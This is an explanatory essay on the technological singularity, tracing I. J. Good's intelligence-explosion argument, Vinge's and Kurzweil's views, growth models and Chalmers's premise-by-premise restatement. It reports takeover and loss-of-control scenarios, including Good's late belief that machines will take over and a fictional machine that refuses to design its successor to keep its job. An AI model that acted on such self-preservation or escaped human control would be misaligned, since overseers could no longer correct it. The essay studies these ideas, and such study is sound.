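# The technological singularity: Good's intelligence explosion and whether to love or fear AI

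## What people mean by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by machines far more intelligent than people. Most current versions of the idea go back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Some philosophers and computer scientists take this prospect very seriously, while others think it is closer to religion than to science.

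Part of the disagreement about the singularity is over what the word means. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and complained that writers slide between them, sometimes within a single essay. People arguing about "the singularity" can therefore find that they have no real disagreement, or that they share no common ground.

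### Where the word comes from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced the word "singularity" to this discussion in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life as we know it could not continue.

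This sentence is Ulam's summary of an undated conversation, though later writers often treat it as von Neumann's own forecast. A letter in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Ulam Obituary* file shows that Ulam wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence is about technology and civilisation in general, not thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science.

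The American historian Henry Adams had similar ideas before von Neumann. In 1904 he proposed a law of acceleration, measuring progress by how much coal society burned. In 1909 he described history as a curve approaching a vertical line and put the end point at about 2025.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, by his own account in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a turning point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. His complaint was partly professional, since a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a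 nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. The paper listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He thought a machine that ran such experiments much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

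Vinge distinguished this from von Neumann's idea. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote; without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also described a future without a singularity, in which hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and the world would settle into a golden age that was also "an end of progress".

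Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where some regularity breaks down and the rules change, and that no quantity has to become infinite. The name has misled people into expecting something infinite because a mathematical function can have a singularity where its value goes to infinity. Some critics dismiss the whole idea, arguing that nothing physical does that. A few authors do use the strict sense. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and says the laws of physics will probably prevent one.

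### Acceleration, horizon and explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, sorted the main uses of "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sandberg's main groupings are much the same.

*Accelerating change* is the view that technological advances speed up later ones, so that each century brings more change than the one before. Its best-known advocate is the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". In its strong form, the view is that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict roughly when a given invention will arrive.

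Vinge contributed the idea of the *event horizon*, named after the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer sees nothing. In its strong form, the idea is that nobody can predict what a mind cleverer than their own will do. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

Good contributed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so improvements multiply until they reach a physical limit.

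The three views support one another in their modest forms but, as Yudkowsky points out, conflict in their strong forms. Suppose a forecaster extends today's curve for computer speed to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. If the strong horizon claim is right, the forecaster cannot know what happens after that arrival. The strong explosion claim implies that the curve is wrong, because progress will be faster than it predicts.

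The three can also come apart entirely.

Computer chips are a real example of acceleration alone. For decades computing power doubled every two years or so, and each doubling added more than the last. But people did the inventing throughout, the next doubling was fairly easy to predict, and the world remained comprehensible.

What Sandberg calls a linear takeover would produce a horizon without the other two. For example, human intelligence might stay at 100 on some scale, while machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year because human engineers keep making the same modest improvements. The machines match people in year 30 and reach 190 in year 60. Progress has not accelerated, and no machine has improved another. But if Vinge is right that we can't outguess a better mind, the future becomes unpredictable soon after year 30. The change might even feel like an explosion because, as Sandberg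 notes, people are poor at telling apart degrees of less-than-human intelligence. The machines would look stuck for decades and then seem to leap.

An intelligence explosion could happen without a long history of accelerating change. Technology in general might have stagnated for a generation when one laboratory builds a program that can improve itself faster and faster. The explosion need not be unpredictable either. A weak chess player can foresee losing to Deep Blue without being able to foresee its moves. Similarly, if the laboratory knew its program's goal, it could foresee something about the result.

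Of the three, the strong horizon claim is the hardest to believe. Vinge did not stick to it. In his 1993 paper he made a vague forecast about life after the singularity, discussing how bad it might be, with human extinction as one possibility.

### Three things a singularity hypothesis must specify

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, tried to find what all these accounts have in common. They had asked economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others to state exactly what they were claiming and how anyone could refute it. They found that in every account, the growth of some quantity accelerates and a discontinuity in human history follows. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, draws on their analysis but treats the quantity as a separate component. In his version, anyone who proposes a singularity hypothesis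 has to name a quantity, claim that its growth accelerates, and claim that this acceleration leads to a discontinuity.

Authors differ most over which quantity they track. Kurzweil tracks the computing power that a dollar buys. The physicist Eric Chaisson tracks the energy flowing through each gram of a system, such as a galaxy or an aeroplane. The economist Robin Hanson tracks the size of the economy. According to Hanson's figures, as quoted by Hutter, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once people farmed, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of that kind could bring the doubling time down to a month or even a week. Good's quantity was intelligence. Evidence about one of these quantities is not, by itself, evidence about another. Cheaper computing may help to produce more intelligent machines, but a chart of computing prices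 does not measure how intelligent they are.

The discontinuity also needs specifying. Thorstad finds that most advocates have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, though it is far from obvious what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean. Chaisson accepts everything except the discontinuity. He expects superintelligence and thinks that change is accelerating, but sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones in the history of the universe. Eden (2016), who describes Chaisson's position this way in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, lists superintelligence as a separate element alongside acceleration and discontinuity, whereas the earlier chapter had taken it as implied.

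Eden also warns that the word covers two quite different futures. In one, machines become superintelligent and people do not. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology. Writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as a promise, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "accelerating" is imprecise. If a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years, its later values depend on the type of growth.

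Under *linear* growth, a quantity gains the same amount in each period, here half a unit a year. Under *exponential* growth, it gains the same percentage in each period, so the doubling time stays fixed, here at two years. Under *hyperbolic* growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, then three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). The formula is 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years.

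| Time | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 years | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 1,998 years | about 20 years | about a day and a half short of 4 years |

Hutter justifies the halving intervals with an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers are programs running on those computers, then each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next two years' worth of work.

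Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that something growing by 2 percent a year, a typical rate for an economy, needs almost 350 years to multiply by a thousand. Something that doubles every two years still needs 20 years. That is quick by historical standards, but most authors who write about an intelligence explosion mean something faster. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

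Exponential growth accelerates if one measures the amount added each year, but not if one measures the percentage added, which stays the same. Hyperbolic growth accelerates on both measures, so predicting it is a much stronger claim than predicting exponential growth and needs better evidence.

The infinity in a hyperbolic growth curve is a property of the formula, not of the quantity it describes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to the growth of world population, and it reached infinity in 2026. The curve fit past data well, but growth slowed in the following decades, and the population in 2026 is finite. Such a curve doesn't show what will end the trend, but Sandberg argues that it can still be informative, since it may describe growth well for a while and show that something must change before the critical date.

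### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*Human-level AI* and *superintelligence* describe what a machine can do, though people often use both terms to mean the singularity. Human-level AI can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. A superintelligence, which Good called an ultraintelligent machine, far surpasses people at such tasks. An intelligence explosion is a process by which machines might become that capable, and the singularity is the break in history that might result.

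Human-level AI could arrive without an explosion. A program as good as a competent AI researcher amounts to one more researcher, and a million copies amount to a very large research staff. Whether progress then accelerates into an explosion depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder. Vinge thought there was "little doubt" that superhuman machines would soon follow human-level ones. He may be right, but this prediction needs an argument, because it does not follow from the definition of human-level AI.

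Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. In the linear takeover, people build it gradually through ordinary engineering. It could even arrive suddenly without an explosion. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce big enough leaps in ability to reach superintelligence before machines start improving themselves. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects it to build up gradually. The speed of the transition is therefore a separate question from whether an explosion happens. In his 2005 talk, Vinge called a transition that takes years a "soft takeoff" and one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours a "hard takeoff". He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

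Speed of thought is different from quality of thought. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach a single human insight, even after a thousand years of dog thoughts. A human mind running a million times faster would be formidable but superhuman in a weak sense, while a mind that could think things no human ever could would be superhuman in a strong sense. Faster chips alone might produce the weak kind of superhuman mind.

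AI safety researchers now rarely use the word "singularity" and prefer narrower terms, according to AISafety.info. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by what would drive them. The first type needs only better AI software, the second also needs AI to design better chips, and the third also needs AI to speed up the building of chip factories. Training a new model takes much less time than building a factory, so a software-only explosion could begin soonest.

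## I. J. Good's argument of 1965 and his later change of mind

Good (1965) describes the intelligence explosion in three sentences near the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper of about fifty pages. Most of the rest is about how brains store and recall words, because he mainly wanted to work out how to build an ultraintelligent machine. He had been thinking about the subject, on and off, since the Second World War.

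### From Bletchley Park to the Perceptron

Good was a Cambridge mathematician and strong chess player who joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in May 1941. He became the main statistician in the team led by Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), he told the statistician David Banks that he and Turing used to discuss machine intelligence and automatic chess. He also helped design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer for breaking German ciphers, according to the IEEE Computer Society.

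In 1951 Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012), lists this passage before anything by Good. In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) reviewed a book on computers and remarked that a nearly human or superhuman machine could become "a modern oracle". He guessed that a machine would overtake people at about the point where it could do its own programming, but he did not yet suggest that an intelligence explosion would follow.

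Good raised the idea of an explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. Good had mixed feelings about it. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, nobody had properly reported the experiments, and the first achievement Good credited him with was choosing a good name. But Good thought the general approach was worth pursuing, and near the end of the lecture he discussed what a successful artificial brain might do.

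Once somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. Good wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. So it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

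He also expected the change to be sudden, because an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was near a critical size. The world would then go from having no very good machines to having a great many in a very short time. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the film-maker James Barrat dates the evaluation to 1960 and the idea of an intelligence explosion to talks in 1962. But the IBM lecture shows that Good had the idea by the end of 1958.

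In 1962, according to the biographical archive MacTutor, Good edited an anthology of "partly baked ideas" and contributed a chapter to it. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) predicted that the machines would cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing efficient robots. They would need to make useful political and economic suggestions just to make up for these problems. Good wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He was not worried about America and Russia building the first two, because the machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together.

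### The argument in five steps

The 1965 version is the famous one:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
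5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 1 is a definition, so it needs no defence, although somebody still has to show that such a machine is possible. Step 2 is hard to dispute. Making a better machine may also take experiments, materials and factories, but Good was talking only about design.

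Step 3 almost follows from the first two, but Good compared the machine with any one person, while teams design computers. A machine could be a better designer than every member of the team that built it and still be worse than the whole team. Running many copies of the machine might solve this, but Good expected the first one to be extremely expensive.

Good gave very little support for step 4, where the argument needs it. The one obstacle he discussed comes from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. For the explosion itself, he only cited three of his own earlier works. The 1951 review does not describe an explosion. In the IBM lecture he said that the explosion will "clearly occur", and in the 1962 chapter he wrote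 that there would "unquestionably" be "an explosive development in science", by which he meant faster than any science had ever developed before. Between 1962 and 1965 he went from predicting an explosion in science to predicting one in intelligence, and he gave no separate argument for the second.

Good's argument requires more than each machine being able to design a better one. Suppose the first machine scores 200 on some scale, the next gains 20 points, the one after that 10, then 5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, without end, but none ever reaches 240. Good needed a reason to think that the gains would not shrink like this, but he did not give one. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated this assumption as an explicit premise.

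In a 1962 endnote, Good wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise and "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred to think that the limits on human intelligence are bodily. Neurons may already be as small as they can be, and a bigger head might make people top-heavy. A machine would not share those limits. This is a decent reason to expect machines to surpass people, but it doesn't show whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

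In a note at the end of the same chapter, an editor objected that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and gave psychical research as an example. The same could be true of designing better machines, so a version of the objection was in print three years before Good's 1965 paper.

Good gave odds on whether anyone would build an ultraintelligent machine, but he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That is an odd word for a Bayesian statistician, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. Barrat reports that Good would not put the probability of God's existence at zero, because then no evidence could ever have changed his mind.

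Step 5 depends on the proviso about docility, which people who quote the passage often leave out. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the quotation mid-sentence, at "the last invention that man need ever make". This omission makes Good's claim that people could stop inventing things look unconditional, when it holds only if the machine cooperates. Good did not explain how to make it cooperate. He also expected the machine to supply the method of control, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any means of controlling it.

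His earlier texts don't help much more on this point. In 1958 he wanted people to give the machines the right aim, and in 1962 he wrote of machines that were "properly 'motivated'". He considered the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain. That may show that a machine can pursue an aim, but the proviso requires an aim that suits us.

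### Survival, cost and value

The paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not say what would otherwise destroy humanity. Barrat suggests that Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, and thinks he had learned from the codebreaking machines at Bletchley Park that a machine could save the world. The only support Good gave in the paper was a remark that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". Even if that is true, it does not show that people need the machine to survive.

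Good also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if such a machine could be built, an ultraintelligent one could be built for double the cost. He did not explain the figure. In 1962 he had been more optimistic, guessing that a "small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to get from an artificial baby to a baby Newton or better.

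Good had a reason to expect the last stretch to human-level intelligence to be easy. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors were human for only about a million of them. In 1962 he therefore thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. By 1965 he thought the hard part was reaching the level of an ape, because a baby's first efforts to make sense of the world are more remarkable than anything it learns later. If he was right, there is nothing special about the human level, and a machine that reached it could soon go past it. But in the IBM lecture he had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind", so the time it took over each stage may be a poor guide to how long engineers would need.

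Since the machine would cost so much, Good tried to estimate what it would be worth. C. F. Carter, writing on economic growth, had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world. Good used this figure as a unit and valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million.

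He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be hugely negative. The human race might become redundant. He also raised ethical questions, such as whether the machines could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. But the machines might also solve the social problems they created, along with older ones "created by microbes and men". Such machines, he wrote, "will be feared and respected, and perhaps even loved", though he did not say who would love them or why. The whole subject seemed to him "very real and urgent".

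### The machine Good had in mind

Good's comparison of machines with the brain led him to bet on neural networks. The human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and many of them work at once. Electronic parts would soon be perhaps a million times faster than neurons, but Good doubted that speed alone would make up for the difference. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working simultaneously. He allowed that he might be wrong, because some of the brain's complexity may guard against unreliable neurons, and a machine with reliable parts might manage with less.

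He suggested giving many of the artificial neurons a tiny radio transmitter and receiver to save wiring. Tuning two neurons to nearly the same frequency would connect them, and the machine would learn by sharpening the tuning of useful connections. People would teach it much as they teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. Today's leading AI systems are indeed very large neural networks running on highly parallel chips, but they don't use radio to connect their neurons.

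Much of the paper is about how such a network could handle meaning. Good started from a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a word or a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for up to about half a second. Good added that when an assembly breaks up, smaller groups within it, or "subassemblies", stay active for longer, typically about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly comes next.

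This could explain how some people recite hundreds of digits of pi. They can't work out the next digit from the last one alone, because every digit occurs many times. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch they have learned, the last six are enough. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. Each recent digit leaves traces that fade at different rates, so the traces still active at any moment would show which digits came before and in what order.

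On this theory, the physical form of a statement's meaning is the set of subassemblies that the statement leaves active, and two statements mean nearly the same thing if they leave nearly the same set active. Good thought that brains store meanings because this takes fewer links. If each idea can be worded in a hundred ways, linking two ideas through all their wordings takes 10,000 links, while linking their meanings takes one. He did not claim to have proved any of this. He wanted it to lend some support to his belief that a network could pick up meaning through training, so that its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning first.

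Good thus spent about forty pages on how the first ultraintelligent machine might work, and one sentence on why an explosion would follow.

### From survival to extinction

Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though he described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions. He had earlier been bolder, guessing in the IBM lecture that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. No one built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century, so his forecast was wrong, as many later ones were. This error does not refute his argument for an explosion, which is about what happens once the machine exists.

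In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still expected the ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he now proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. He remained hopeful about international relations and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries.

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After his death Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, who remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In the biography Good quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, said it dated from the Cold War, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'".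 He thought that people were lemmings and that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over".

Barrat had counted Good among the optimists and calls this a U-turn. The term fits the opening sentence, but Good had never thought the machines safe. He had mentioned extermination in 1958, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. In 1998 he did not retract his claim that there would be an intelligence explosion. He seems to have given up only one part of the five steps, the proviso that people could keep the machine under control.

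His reason concerned people more than machines. In 1962 he had expected an American and a Russian machine to settle their countries' rivalry by joining together. By 1998 he thought rivalry between countries would make a takeover impossible to prevent, presumably because no country would dare to hold back while the others went ahead. He did not explain why a takeover would have to end in extinction, since machines could rule people without killing them. He wrote only that he "suspects" it, and a few sentences in an unpublished biography are thin evidence of how carefully he had worked this out.

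## Chalmers's version of the argument, premise by premise

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, restated Good's argument to make explicit its missing assumption that the gains do not shrink from one machine to the next. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument in numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to pick the premise they think is false. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper and then, in 2012, a symposium of 26 commentaries on it. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about fifteen commentators who endorsed the idea or discussed it sympathetically, and about seven who rejected it outright. Only three of the seven had engaged with his premises in detail.

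He uses three labels. *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. *AI+* is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
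4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, allowing a little extra for the last two steps.

Each line includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop could be one. Even with this proviso, the premises can be false. If machines turned out to be incapable of designing better machines, premise 3 would be false, because lacking the ability does not count as a defeater.

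The argument sets generous deadlines, and in 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100. In the symposium, the economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because cultural growth and rising IQ scores would bring superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the timing. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Culture and the economy may be more powerful, but Chalmers saw little reason to expect them to produce such a large change within centuries.

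### Premise 1: human-level AI

Chalmers's main argument is that people could copy the brain. The brain seems to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey natural laws, like every other organ. People will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. A machine that behaves like a person counts as AI because Chalmers defines intelligence here by behaviour alone, which lets him put off the question of whether the machine would really understand anything. In 2012 he offered a rough timetable: the rest of this century to simulate individual neurons and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

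His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, ought to be able to produce it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine a gap in this reasoning. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced it there. So we may learn little about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the fact that it evolved here.

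How damaging this is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this rule. Anyone who rejects it needs other evidence, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses.

Re-running evolution on a computer would also take a huge amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, a century of progress would barely reach the bottom of that range. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but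 nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Chalmers now gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role because of doubts about selection effects and complexity.

### Premise 2: from AI to AI+

An *extendible* method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers argues that people will build AI by an extendible method, or by one that soon leads to an extendible method, and premise 2 then follows. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as he points out, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system further. Today's leading AI systems are built with machine learning, which supports his argument.

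Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to support premise 1, but emulation alone does not lead to AI+, because beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He answers that emulated brains, running very fast or in large groups, would help researchers find an extendible method.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted that any of the proposed routes is extendible. The *Introduction* to the symposium (Awret, 2012) summarises his view that advances in hardware, for example, depend on breakthroughs nobody can predict. McDermott added that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 needs only a small extension. But by Chalmers's own definitions, the extension has to run from the intelligence of the average person to beyond that of the most intelligent one, which may not be small.

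### Premise 3: the proportionality thesis

The last step is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers derives it from his *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and the best machine they can design scores 110. The machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, so according to the thesis it can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, with a score of at least 121. That machine can design one that scores at least 133, and so on.

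Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail, and that diminishing returns are the most serious way it could. The table compares a gain that stays at 10 percent with one that starts at 10 percent and shrinks by a fifth each time.

| Generation | Score if the gain stays at 10% | Shrinking gain | Score if the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 8% | 119 |
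| 3 | 133 | 6.4% | 126 |
| 4 | 146 | 5.1% | 133 |
| 5 | 161 | 4.1% | 138 |
| 6 | 177 | 3.3% | 143 |
| 7 | 195 | 2.6% | 147 |
| 8 | 214 | 2.1% | 150 |
| 9 | 236 | 1.7% | 152 |
| 10 | 259 | 1.3% | 154 |
| Eventual limit | none | 0% | about 163 |

With a constant gain, the score grows without limit and passes 10,000, a hundred times the human score, in generation 49. With the shrinking gain, it never gets beyond about 163. The scores are close for the first two or three generations, so an observer could not tell from early results which kind of growth was under way. In Chalmers's own example, the gain shrinks faster, halving each time, and the limit is about 121.

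Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can continue without limit even when each gain is smaller than the last, if the gains shrink slowly enough. Suppose the score starts at 100, and the first generation adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 3⅓, and the *n*th 10/*n*. The score has no ceiling, but it takes more than 12,000 generations to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

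Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of machine, over perhaps a hundred generations. But those generations also have to be short. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations have to fit into a few decades. Over thirty years, each could take only about seven months. To support this timescale, Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

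McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers correctly replied that his definition excludes such a series, because it requires each generation to be more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. This does little to answer the objection, because a definition cannot guarantee that a machine meeting it will ever exist. Whether one will exist depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers agreed that the whole argument may depend on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

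Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI++ would have to compute things that ordinary computers cannot, and that no ordinary computer could create such a machine. Chalmers answered that the abilities of mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be within the powers of an ordinary computer, so abilities well beyond Einstein's could be too.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a later formal argument, which rates a machine by the size of the infinite numbers, or "computable ordinals", that it knows. If a machine knows the program of a machine it designs, and knows that its product is truthful, it can work out everything the product knows about these numbers and go one step further. The designer therefore always scores higher than its product, unless several designers collaborate. Chalmers's reply to Bringsjord also applies here, since this ranking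 has little to do with intelligence in the ordinary sense. The argument also requires the designer to know that its product is truthful, and the engineers who train today's AI systems do not know that about theirs.

A parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, is harder to dismiss. It starts with a superteacher, who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests two flaws. It is far from clear that anyone could train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, because the brain has limited capacity. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. One possible answer is that a designer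 can change the machine's capacity, while a teacher must work with the pupil's existing brain.

### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

So far the argument has assumed that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured on a scale. Many researchers doubt this, and Chalmers shows that the argument works without this assumption. He needs only two abilities, which he calls G and H. A system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is an ability people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then absent defeaters G will explode and H will increase with it.

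For example, G might be programming ability and H the ability to reason. A machine that programs better than its makers could write an even better programmer, which might also reason better. The argument doesn't require anyone to decide whether the result is "intelligent". But G could increase without H. Machines might become much better programmers without getting any better at, say, making peace. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He thinks enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting, partly because G only has to bring the ability to *create* systems with H. A brilliant designer could, for instance, design a happy machine without being happy itself.

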